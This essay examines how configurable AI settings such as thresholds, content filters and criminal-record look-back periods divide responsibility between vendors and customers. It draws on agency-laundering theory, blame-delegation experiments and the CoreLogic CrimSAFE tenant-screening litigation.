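# Configurable AI and the Shifting of Blame Between Vendors and Customers

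## What can an AI customer configure, and who can be held responsible?

Companies that sell AI systems to other organisations often let the customer decide part of the system's behaviour. A landlord can choose which criminal records count against an applicant, and a game studio can choose how much violent language a chatbot may produce. A setting is anything about the system's behaviour that the customer can change, and its default is the value it has until someone changes it. Settings are useful because customers use the same software for very different purposes. But they also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm, because the seller can point out that the customer made the choice, and the customer can reply that the seller decided which options to offer.

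### One rejected application

Suppose a family applies to rent a flat. The landlord enters their details into a tenant-screening service, which returns a background report. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, says such reports contain credit history, civil and criminal records, credit scores and a proprietary risk score, and that many landlords base their decision on the risk score. The family's report lists an old shoplifting charge, which falls within the criteria the landlord chose when signing up for the service, and the landlord rejects the application.

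The screening company is the vendor, which built the system and supplies it to other organisations. The landlord is the deployer, the customer that uses the system on its own applicants. The family are the affected persons. They have no contract with the screening company, had no say in choosing it, and will not know which setting led to their rejection unless somebody tells them.

Vendor and deployer are roles in a transaction, and one company can hold both. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations and found firms that held several positions at once. OpenAI, for instance, runs a research lab, supplies models to other companies and deploys its own chatbot. A start-up that builds a screening tool on a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that other companies build products on) is both the deployer of that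 model and the landlord's vendor.

### What the deployer can change

The simplest setting is a threshold, the score at which a system's output triggers an action. Amazon's face-matching software compares two photographs and returns a similarity score between 0 and 100. *Rekognition face matching*, a product notice for customers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states that the customer's workflow, not the software, determines whether two faces match, through a threshold, human judgement or both. AWS gives example thresholds of 95 for identity checks and 80 for sorting photographs. It keeps control of the training data, how the model computes the score, and the documentation customers rely on when choosing a threshold.

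When a product has configurable selection criteria, the deployer chooses which facts count. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, described how this works in CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records for landlords. The landlord chooses the type of offence, its severity or outcome (such as a felony conviction or a lesser charge) and how far back to look (up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges). The vendor supplies the database, with records from more than 800 jurisdictions, and sorts the offences into categories. It also decides what range to offer. A 99-year limit covers any conviction in an applicant's adult life, so landlords can impose what amounts to a permanent bar.

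Some settings are on/off switches. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that customers building AI applications on the company's platform can turn on or off a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. Microsoft built this detector and turned it on by default. It also built a detector for malicious instructions hidden inside documents and a filter for personal information, but left both off by default.

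Filters for harmful content usually have levels. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes four levels for each category of content, from blocking most of it to no filter at all. For recent models the default is no filter, because Google considers them safe enough without one. Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, and no customer can change this floor. Microsoft starts its customers at a medium level and requires approval before they turn the filters off, although its *Default safety policies* describes all of its safety policies as configurable. Each vendor also decides what its levels measure. Google's refer to the probability that content is unsafe and Microsoft's to how severe it is, so "low" on one scale has little to do with "low" on the other.

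Deployers of language models can also write standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation, such as an instruction to answer only questions about tenancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. Customers can change tone, depth and even point of view, though a default such as truthfulness gives way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. A deployer may therefore write a sensible instruction and still get the wrong behaviour, and it cannot repair the model's original training.

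Finally, some vendors let a customer train the model further on the customer's own data. A landlord, for example, might train a screening model on records of past tenancies. Further training changes the model itself, and the customer is responsible for the examples it supplies. The vendor still chose the original training data, which the customer usually cannot inspect, and it decides how much further training to allow and what to tell customers about the side effects.

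### How a threshold works

Suppose a deployer screens 10,000 people for fraud, and 100 of them have committed it. The model gives everyone a score, and the deployer sets the threshold for flagging someone. With a low threshold, the deployer catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. With a high threshold, it catches 60 and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
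|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 90 | 60 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| People wrongly flagged | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 15% | 55% |

Even a 5% error rate produces mostly wrong flags here, because the people who should pass outnumber the true cases by 99 to 1. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 30 more true cases but adds about 445 wrong flags, or roughly 15 for each extra true case. A deployer that prefers the low threshold is in effect judging that missing one true case is at least 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging one person. It may have good reasons for that, since it knows its own business. But most of the harm from a wrong flag falls on the person flagged, and a deployer can easily give that harm too little weight.

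Engineers plot these choices on a ROC curve, which shows, for every possible threshold, the share of true cases caught against the share of other people wrongly flagged. Google's *ROC and AUC*, a lesson for developers, explains the curve and recommends choosing a point on it by asking which error would do more harm. The deployer can choose any point on the curve by changing the threshold. But if no point catches 90 true cases while wrongly flagging only 50 people, a deployer that wants those results needs a better model, which the vendor would have to build.

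Error rates also depend on the deployer's own data. AWS expects the same software to have different error rates for a customer that checks sharp, well-lit selfies from a phone and one that uses a dim doorway camera. The number of faces searched also affects how many false matches a customer gets. In an outside laboratory's test on high-quality identity photographs, with the threshold at 95, the software correctly separated different people at least 99.99988% of the time in each of six demographic groups. At that minimum rate, it makes about one false match in 830,000 comparisons, so a customer that searches for one face in a collection of a million should expect about one false match per search.

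AWS tells customers to test the software on their own images and adjust the threshold until they are satisfied with the results. This is sound advice, and a customer that ignores it has weaker grounds for complaint. But a small deployer may lack the labelled data for such a test and have to rely on the vendor's published figures. Amazon's statement that the customer decides what counts as a match describes the software accurately but leaves out much about who controls the errors.

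### Liability, moral responsibility and blame

Responsibility can mean at least three things. A party is legally liable if a court or regulator can make it pay or change its conduct. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame or praise for what happened. Public blame falls on whichever party the press and the people affected hold responsible, rightly or wrongly.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. A deployer who can change a setting has some control over the outcome but may not be able to foresee it. The entry gives the example of judges in several US states who consulted risk scores for sentencing and parole without fully understanding how the software calculated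 the probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that putting every regulatory duty on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. In its account, developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers, who are often smaller and less technically able, customise the models in the places where harm occurs.

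When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to determine who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up on accident reports all contributed, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. But many of those involved could have acted differently, so this difficulty does not mean that nobody was at fault.

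*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats responsibility as a matter of degree. In one example, a device causes damage only when a user rolls the same number five times in a row, a chance of about 0.01%, and a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the designer to the user. In another, a deployer cut a chatbot's memory between a user's messages, so the system failed to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a school's map and local gun shops. This moves responsibility away from the company that built the underlying model and towards the deployer. Both judgements seem reasonable, but the warning example applies only partly to tenant screening, because the user who reads the device's warning also decides whether to roll, while a screening company's warning goes to the landlord and the family who lose the flat may never see it. A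 vendor that adds a setting mainly so it can blame someone else also comes close to what philosophers call agency laundering, which is hiding one's own responsibility by giving another party a causal part in the outcome.

A party can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. A landlord that has promised to cover the vendor's legal losses may have to pay for an error in the vendor's database that the landlord could not have detected, even though it is hardly at fault. A vendor may foresee that some landlords will use a harsh setting badly, offer it anyway, and still owe no damages, because the law can require a closer link to the harm than foresight.

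People can assign blame before it is clear what the customer could configure or who can be held responsible. The Spokesman-Review's headline *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) names the software vendor but not the employers who used the software, although the claim was still an allegation. *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), a guest opinion piece in CalMatters, criticizes automated systems that sway rental companies' decisions and leave rejected families with little recourse. Readers may well blame the computer, which cannot pay damages or change a policy.

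### How the law assigns liability

Vendors and deployers use contracts to divide the cost of future claims, often through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims. These promises can depend on settings. For example, Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment protects customers against copyright claims, but in some scenarios they must keep certain filters on to stay covered. The rejected family did not sign the contract between the two companies, so it does not take away any claims they may have against either one.

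Legislators and agencies use regulation to set duties before harm occurs. The US Fair Housing Act prohibits refusing to rent a home, or otherwise making it unavailable, because of race or national origin. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile reports on consumers to show people their own files once they prove who they are. A single rejected rental application can therefore raise one legal question about the refusal and another about the vendor's handling of the file.

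A court assigns liability after the fact, and the person suing must prove the elements of the claim. Two of those elements often come up in disputes over settings.

Disparate impact is a rule's disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A landlord that rejects everyone with a conviction might refuse a larger share of Hispanic applicants than of white ones, even though the rule doesn't mention ethnicity. The Second Circuit sets out the three steps US courts use to test such housing claims. First, the claimant must show that the practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory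 effect. Settings could matter a good deal at this last step, because a menu that offers both a seven-year limit and a 99-year one makes it easy for the claimant to identify a milder alternative.

Proximate cause is a causal link close enough for the law to impose liability. Under the Fair Housing Act, a claimant must show a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the injury; showing that the harm was foreseeable is not enough. Courts require this because housing is so tied to economic and social life that one violation can have far-reaching effects, and Congress gave no sign of wanting a remedy for all of them. The requirement favours companies that are only indirectly involved in a refusal. The vendor in the CoreLogic case escaped liability under the Act because the judges found that it had not caused the denial of housing.

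## When does offering a setting amount to shifting blame?

A party shifts blame when it arranges control, or the appearance of control, so that another party is held responsible for harm the first could have prevented. A vendor that lets landlords choose a threshold may be doing this, or it may simply be selling them something they need, and the setting can look the same on the screen either way. To tell the difference, an investigator can ask what the landlord could know when choosing and how the vendor explains itself when something goes wrong. The vendor's reason for building the setting also matters, but it is much harder to find out.

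### The case for settings

Deployers work under different laws. One city may forbid landlords to consider a conviction from ten years ago that another city lets them consider, so a single fixed rule would either cause landlords in the first city to break the law or hold everyone to the stricter limit. Deployers also have different purposes. A children's tutoring company, for example, needs a stricter violence filter than a game studio.

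Landlords also differ in how much risk they can bear. A company with 2,000 flats can absorb a few months of unpaid rent more easily than a widow who lets the ground floor of her house. A vendor that fixes the threshold decides for both of them how many reliable tenants to turn away to avoid one who doesn't pay. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which came out of a Microsoft-funded research project, warns that an AI agent built by another company may have a very different tolerance for risk from its user's, and that the user may struggle to notice or correct the difference.

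A setting also lets customers use local knowledge. A university that rents rooms to 19-year-olds knows it can learn almost nothing about them from a short credit history, so it can lower the threshold. And if every landlord in a town relied on one vendor's fixed cut-off, a family rejected at one building would be rejected at all of them.

These reasons probably justify most of the settings on sale, but they assume that the deployer understands what the setting does. According to the same paper, the user of an AI system may not know its risks because companies further up the supply chain keep what they know confidential, because those companies are unaware of the risks themselves, or because the risks arise from the way several companies' components interact and appear only in use. A landlord that raises its threshold from 60 to 70 knows its own finances, but it may not know how many more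 good applicants it will lose.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) explains when handing part of a decision to someone or something else becomes a way of hiding one's own responsibility. In its main example, a department chair at a fictional university wants to abolish phlogiston studies, named after a substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning released. She has the authority to do it alone, but she wants to avoid the phlogiston scholars' anger. So she hands the decision to a committee of colleagues who she knows want the same thing, and when the scholars complain, she replies that the committee decided.

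On their definition, an agent launders its agency when all of the following are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain.
2. It ensures that another person, process or thing has a causal part in what happens there.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party or thing does. It can do this openly or by implication.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
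5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events that it is responsible for.

Rubel and colleagues think laundering is wrong because the person doing it fails to give an account of her actions. In their view, being responsible for something means being open to other people's demands for reasons. The chair's colleagues can't ask why she wanted the field gone, since as far as they know she only appointed a committee. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a second chair who also wants to abolish the field and knows that any full committee would vote that way, but delegates because she believes in democratic departments. The second chair owes her colleagues an account of why she set up the committee, and she can give one honestly.

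None of the five conditions mentions intention, so a vendor can meet them even if it never intended the outcome. In 2017, for example, reporters from ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Facebook's automated system would sell advertising aimed at users who had described themselves in their profiles as "Jew hater". A senior executive said Facebook had never intended or anticipated this. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true but still conclude that the company laundered its agency, because it pointed to an algorithm when it owed people an explanation of why it sold advertising with so little human checking. An agent can also launder its agency while meeting all its other duties. The decision to abolish phlogiston studies, for example, may well have been right.

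Responsibility can move from customer to vendor in the same way. Houston's school district tried to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers, whom it identified using proprietary scores from the software company SAS. In the first three years, it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers with poor ratings. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress, but students' progress is a poor measure of what any one teacher contributed, and the teachers had no way to check their scores. A landlord who tells a rejected family "the computer turned you down" does something similar.

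### Two invented vendors

Suppose two companies, Harrow and Linden, each sell a tenant-screening score from 0 to 100 and let the landlord choose the threshold below which an application fails. Harrow has tested its score on past tenancies and shows the results for every threshold next to the control. A threshold of 60 would have rejected 8% of the tenants who went on to pay their rent, and a threshold of 70 would have rejected 19%. Harrow also breaks these figures down by applicant group. Linden offers a slider from "relaxed" to "strict" and shows no figures, because it has never tested its score. Now suppose a landlord using each product chooses the equivalent of 70 and turns away a family that would have paid its rent. Both vendors reply that the landlord set the threshold.

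Both vendors are morally responsible for how often their scores turn away good tenants. A company that sells a product for rejecting people has some duty of care about whom the product will reject, even if the landlord, who makes the decision, has one too. Linden is responsible even if it didn't know its error rate, because it could have run the test that Harrow ran. Rubel and colleagues count what an agent could reasonably have found out as well as what it knew.

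Both vendors also give the landlord a causal part in the outcome, since somebody has to choose a number. By telling complainants that the landlord decided, both imply that the landlord's choice was informed. This is roughly true for Harrow, but for Linden it is false, or at best a guess, because the landlord had only the word "strict" to go on. The definition doesn't require the implied praise to be accurate, so both vendors meet the first three conditions.

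The verdicts differ because Linden obscures its own role and Harrow does not. Harrow's figures show that at 70 the score fails about one good tenant in five, and that Harrow knew this and sold the product anyway. They also show how much of the harm comes from the score and how much from the landlord's decision to move from 60 to 70. Linden's reply conceals that Linden left the landlord to choose a setting without this kind of information. Harrow can account for its part by explaining what it tested and why it offered 70. Linden can only point to the landlord's choice, so it meets all five conditions.

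Rubel and colleagues also reach a split verdict on Uber. The company's app reminded drivers how close they were to their own earnings goals and told them when high "surge" fares were likely. Both messages kept drivers on the road, but Rubel and colleagues find laundering only in the surge forecasts. The reminders were open about their purpose. The forecasts drew in extra drivers and so made surge fares less likely, but Uber's co-founder then said, "The market is setting the price."

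Rubel and colleagues discuss a toy maker that sells a learning robot without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler. They think the company is answerable for any resulting injury, but launders its agency only if it goes on to claim that the machine was too opaque for anyone to foresee the accident. By the same reasoning, Linden was careless when it released an untested slider, but it began to launder its agency only when it answered a complaint by blaming the landlord. A regulator that looked only at the product would therefore miss the laundering.

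Harrow isn't entirely blameless either. It can use its figures to make a different excuse, that the family was simply among the 19%. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes engineers who show that a tumour detector is 94% accurate and then excuse every missed tumour by saying the system is performing as expected. This makes the error rate look like a fact of nature, when people chose the data and the model and decided that 94% was good enough. If Harrow shows its figures to landlords but refuses them to rejected applicants, it has accounted for itself only to its customers, and I expect Rubel and colleagues' last condition would count against it.

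The family has at least as strong a claim to an explanation as the landlord.

### Blame that moves without a plan

Responsibility can also be misplaced without anyone intending it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

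One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but hadn't yet replaced them on that plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

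A landlord using Linden's slider is like the operators at Three Mile Island, with a control but no gauge. Elish's account of autopilot certification also applies. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A vendor whose product "works as documented" can leave its customer in the same position.

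The comparison is limited because Elish writes about individuals, often in an emergency, and about public blame rather than legal liability. The Air France pilots had under five minutes. A landlord can take a month to test a product, or buy another one, and it profits from a strict threshold if the threshold works. The clerk who reads out the rejection fits Elish's description better than the company that employs her. The nearest human also doesn't always take the blame. Elish points out that the press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, partly because months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A critic writing for AIhub adds that operators also quietly correct errors before anything fails, and the AI gets the credit. For example, a clerk who removes false criminal-record matches every morning makes the vendor's database look more accurate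 than it is.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s, and Cooper and colleagues describe the four levels at which she saw it. Often no one person in a company is responsible for all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write different parts of the software, and some parts come from outside. The finished software depends on other software, and all of it depends on hardware. Machine learning adds more hands, because developers build on other companies' foundation models. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a solvable technical challenge.

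It is often easy to trace who chose a setting. A tenant-screening company can log who set the threshold, when, and to what, and there may be only two companies involved, both named in a contract. It is still difficult to decide how much each contributed to the outcome. A log can make this harder if it records the landlord's choice in detail but omits the vendor's decision, years earlier, to offer the option.

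Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners on four continents, including company engineers, university researchers and open-source contributors, to learn how people who build these systems see their own role. Programmers usually build software in modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. Widder and Nafus found that this habit also shapes people's sense of duty. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

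One participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another, who built machine-translation demonstrations, left the problem of bias to whoever used them next and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Remarks like this one sounded to Widder and Nafus like statements of fact rather than excuses. Commercial pressure also encouraged leaving responsibility to clients. One participant worried that raising ethics with every customer would lose sales, and another expected to lose track of what clients did once there were 10,000 of them. But one company cancelled a contract after a customer's unethical use of its software became public, and one team let a project to monitor garment workers stall until the client gave up.

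These interviews suggest that an engineer may innocently write a sentence like "the customer decides" in a product guide, because that is how she sees the division of labour. We learn less from the study about vendors as companies, since the people who choose which options to sell, or draft the contracts, may think quite differently from engineers. Settings also fit the modular picture badly. The makers of a general-purpose library may not know how anyone uses it, but a vendor has to think about landlords to design a menu of criminal offences and look-back periods for them.

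### Does delegating a decision move the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, the economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in the laboratory with 920 students in Zurich, using seven versions of a game. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for each player, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. In some versions, A could instead hand the choice to B, who had to make it. After the choice, one receiver, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

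When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the receivers punished mainly B and almost spared A. People in A's position seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when the receivers could punish as when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, the receivers kept punishing mainly B even as they gained experience, and delegation grew more common.

Two variations come closer to a vendor's position. In one, A could delegate only to a die roll, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. This shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. If this result carries over, a vendor deflects more blame by pointing to its customer than to its algorithm. In the other, A could bring about the unfair split only by handing the choice to B. A's position resembles that of a screening company, which can't reject a family itself but can give a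 landlord the means to do so. A escaped slightly less of the blame in this variation.

Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which a player could either keep $10 from a recipient directly or take it from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with the recipient. Observers punished the player less for going through the intermediary, even though the intermediary had no real choice. A customer choosing from a vendor's short menu has more freedom than the intermediary had, so the vendor might expect to avoid at least as much blame.

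Delegation can change conduct as well as blame. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a task in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to instruct a machine to report for them, about 75% stayed honest if they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three. That fell to between 12% and 16% if they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

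Linden's slider looks much like that dial. A landlord who would hesitate to write "reject one good tenant in five" may be comfortable with "strict". This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment tested vendors. In Zurich the receivers saw every move and knew what A could have done, whereas a rejected family may not know that a threshold exists. The receivers were also punishing fellow students over small sums, and A had no contract with B, no reputation and no lawyers. The Nature study measured how people instructed machines, not whom anyone would blame, and the researchers who supplied its interfaces had nothing to gain from the cheating. To test vendors, researchers would need to show people the same rejection with control divided differently between two companies, and ask who should pay.

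### What would show a vendor's motive?

Companies can benefit from unclear responsibility, and some scholars think this deserves more suspicion. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) objects that research tends to treat missing accountability as a defect to fix, when some organisations benefit from it and keep it in place. But the fact that a company benefits from unclear responsibility is only weak evidence that anyone planned it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains grew through many separate transactions with little shared planning, and that the resulting assumption of minimal responsibility happens to suit the most powerful companies in them.

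Internal documents would be the best evidence. A design memo might record that landlords in three cities had asked for a shorter look-back period, or that the legal department wanted a control it could point to in court. Emails might show that a vendor ran the test Linden never ran and withheld the results from customers. Outsiders rarely see such material unless a lawsuit forces the company to hand it over.

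Contracts are easier to get, but people tend to infer too much from them. A clause making the customer solely responsible for its decisions shows how the vendor wants to divide liability. It is weak evidence of why a particular slider exists, because software companies have disclaimed liability in standard terms for decades, whatever their products could do. Some combinations of terms are stronger evidence. If a vendor made the customer responsible for choosing a safe threshold but also forbade it to test the software or publish the results, the vendor would be assigning a duty while withholding the means to perform it. Even then, the vendor might be protecting trade secrets, which, as Cooper and colleagues note, companies already cite when they refuse independent audits.

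A company's marketing can contradict what it says elsewhere about responsibility. In a 2015 statement quoted by Elish, Elon Musk said that Tesla's new steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but also that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". A vendor that advertises automatic decisions to landlords and then tells a court that landlords make every decision has misled one of its audiences, and a judge may reasonably ask which. Similar questions arise over how much of a hiring decision belongs to Workday and how much to the employers that use its software. But such a contradiction shows only that the company describes its product differently to different people. The sales team may have exaggerated what the software does, and the engineers may have added the setting for ordinary reasons before the advertisement or the lawsuit.

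Occasionally a company sells blame shifting openly. Bartling and Fischbacher found a consultancy, the McShane Group, that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent management could start afresh without the resentment. The firm presumably also supplied real expertise. Bartling and Fischbacher treat avoiding blame as one motive for delegating, alongside better information and lack of time.

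A vendor may likewise add a look-back control because local laws differ, and its lawyers may also welcome it. An employee who works on the control may have both purposes in mind and not know which mattered more to her. Proving that blame was part of the motive therefore wouldn't show that landlords should lose the control, nor would good intentions excuse a vendor that left them to use it without knowing its effects. A more practical test is whether the vendor would have built the same control if it could never mention it in its own defence. Harrow probably would have, since landlords need a threshold and its figures help them choose one. Linden might have too, but it would have had much more reason to find out what "strict" does.

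## Is a tenant-screening company liable when the landlord sets the criteria?

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the company behind the screening product CrimSAFE, responded to a discrimination claim by arguing that its customer had chosen the settings, and it won. In February 2026 the Second Circuit held that the landlord's choices, not CoreLogic's design of the product, had kept a disabled man out of his mother's building. The same company, renamed SafeRent Solutions, settled a second lawsuit, Louis v. SafeRent, before trial. In that case, tenants challenged a score whose workings landlords could not see.

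### CrimSAFE's settings

Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut heard ten days of evidence in the CoreLogic case. Her findings in the *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023) describe the product in detail.

Landlords set their criteria in a grid with 36 rows, one for each type of offence in CoreLogic's database, and four columns, for felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each cell the landlord entered a number of years, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. If it entered five for assault convictions, the software flagged a conviction from four years earlier and ignored one from six years earlier. The on-screen instructions asked for the number of years for which the landlord wanted "to decline an applicant". When landlords wanted advice, CoreLogic's account managers showed them what other landlords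 had chosen but told them the decision was theirs.

The landlord also chooses which of its staff see the records. By default, every user gets the full report, with the case number, offence and outcome. A landlord can hide these details from some employees by unticking a box labelled "backup data", so that they learn only that a matching record exists. The landlord can also edit the message those employees see. Some customers changed it from the default, "Record(s) Found", to "further review".

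Landlords paid more for CrimSAFE than for CrimCHECK, an unfiltered CoreLogic product that reports every matching record. For the same applicants over the same period, CrimCHECK reported a criminal record for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%. The filter removed more than half of the flags, so people with old or minor records could pass without anyone at the landlord's office reading those records. This is good evidence that the settings met a real need and helped some applicants. But CoreLogic also sold the product as a way for landlords to avoid making decisions. In an August 2015 proposal, it told landlords that the software would deliver an "accept/decline leasing decision" to their staff.

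### From refusal to reversal

An accident in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo with a brain injury and unable to walk or talk. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home. Carmen, his mother and court-appointed conservator, applied for him to live with her in a Connecticut apartment building run by WinnResidential, a large property manager.

That same month the federal housing department, HUD, warned landlords that they could not justify excluding people over arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers on 15 April and reminded them that each was responsible for its own criteria. A WinnResidential vice-president replied that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. When the building's property manager entered Mikhail's details into CrimSAFE on 26 April, WinnResidential's settings still counted pending charges.

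The report listed "Record(s) Found" and included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then follow the company's screening policies. The property manager could not verify the records because WinnResidential had hidden them from its on-site staff. An executive later explained that the company did not want employees who earned leasing commissions to make these decisions. The property manager told Carmen that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

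WinnResidential had also prepared a rejection letter, which never reached the Arroyos. It said that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it. Carmen asked CoreLogic for her son's file anyway. For more than four months the company insisted on a power of attorney, which Mikhail was too badly injured to grant. It then agreed to accept her certificate of conservatorship if the copy showed the court's seal, but the copy she sent did not show it.

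In December 2016, after the Connecticut Fair Housing Center took up the case, Carmen learned from WinnResidential that the record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which dated from before the accident and was still pending. She sent the Pennsylvania court her son's medical history, and by April 2017 the court had withdrawn the charge. She had also complained to Connecticut's human rights commission. WinnResidential told the commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and trusted its screening company's results, although its executives had been able to open the full report all along. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail in June 2017, ten days after a hearing and fourteen months after the refusal, and the landlord's side later paid $50,000 to settle.

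WinnResidential told the commission that it had relied on CoreLogic, and CoreLogic later told the courts that WinnResidential had made the decision. Both statements were largely true. For more than seven months, neither company told Carmen what the record was.

### How the judges reached their decision

Carmen Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that its product led landlords to reject a disproportionate share of Hispanic and Black applicants. After the trial, Bryant ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the company neither denied housing nor made it unavailable. The Second Circuit found that the Center had no standing to sue because its only injury was the money it chose to spend on the issue, which left only Arroyo's claim.

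The appeal judges began by disagreeing with Bryant about whom the Act covers. They read its phrase "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to results, whoever causes them. Courts had already applied the Act to banks, towns and estate agents, so a screening company has no exemption.

But Arroyo still had to prove proximate cause, and the judges applied what they called the first-step rule. Under this rule, a defendant is liable for harm that happens at the first step after its conduct, but not for harm that depends on someone else's further decisions. CoreLogic supplied the software. WinnResidential then chose which records counted, restricted who could read them, set the wording of the report, decided whether anyone would investigate, and turned Mikhail down. Because the refusal depended on WinnResidential's decisions, CoreLogic was not the proximate cause.

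The judges gave considerable weight to CoreLogic's instructions that its customer, WinnResidential, apply its own policies and name an employee to receive the full record. The default message in the report repeated the first instruction. The default level of access also mattered. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had reported bad results to leasing staff while denying them the records they needed for a fair review, but the judges answered that every new user could see everything until WinnResidential changed the settings.

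These notices helped CoreLogic in court much more than they helped Mikhail in the leasing office, where the software displayed a message telling an employee to verify records she could not open. WinnResidential deserves most of the blame for that, because it hid the records and did not ensure that a manager with access reviewed them. But CoreLogic built both controls, and it could have shown staff without access a different message, such as an instruction to send the file to a named manager before telling the applicant anything.

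The evidence about wording was also more mixed than the outcome suggests. Bryant thought that "Record(s) Found" could not be read as a decision, especially beside the credit result, which used the word "decline". But another part of Mikhail's report contained the statement "disqualifying records were found". Bryant discounted much of the marketing that described declining applicants because it was older and conflicted with newer material, yet only eight months before the refusal, CoreLogic had promised to deliver a "leasing decision". She also found that CoreLogic had no significant input into the look-back periods. But CoreLogic's summary for a quarterly meeting with WinnResidential in January 2019 listed the landlord's current settings under a suggestion to "possibly increase" them if its properties had trouble with crime. That was well after Mikhail's case, but the suggestion is hard to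 reconcile with the idea that CoreLogic stayed out of its customers' choices.

The appeal judges treated proximate cause as a finding of fact, which they would overturn only if they were firmly convinced that Bryant had made a mistake. Another trial judge could therefore hear different evidence about a similar product and find that the vendor did cause the refusals. No one decided whether WinnResidential's criteria were discriminatory, because the claim failed before the court reached that question.

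CoreLogic also won on access to the file. Bryant had found that CoreLogic wilfully violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by demanding a document that was impossible to obtain. The appeal judges reversed this because Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic told her what it needed.

### Could CoreLogic have offered fewer options?

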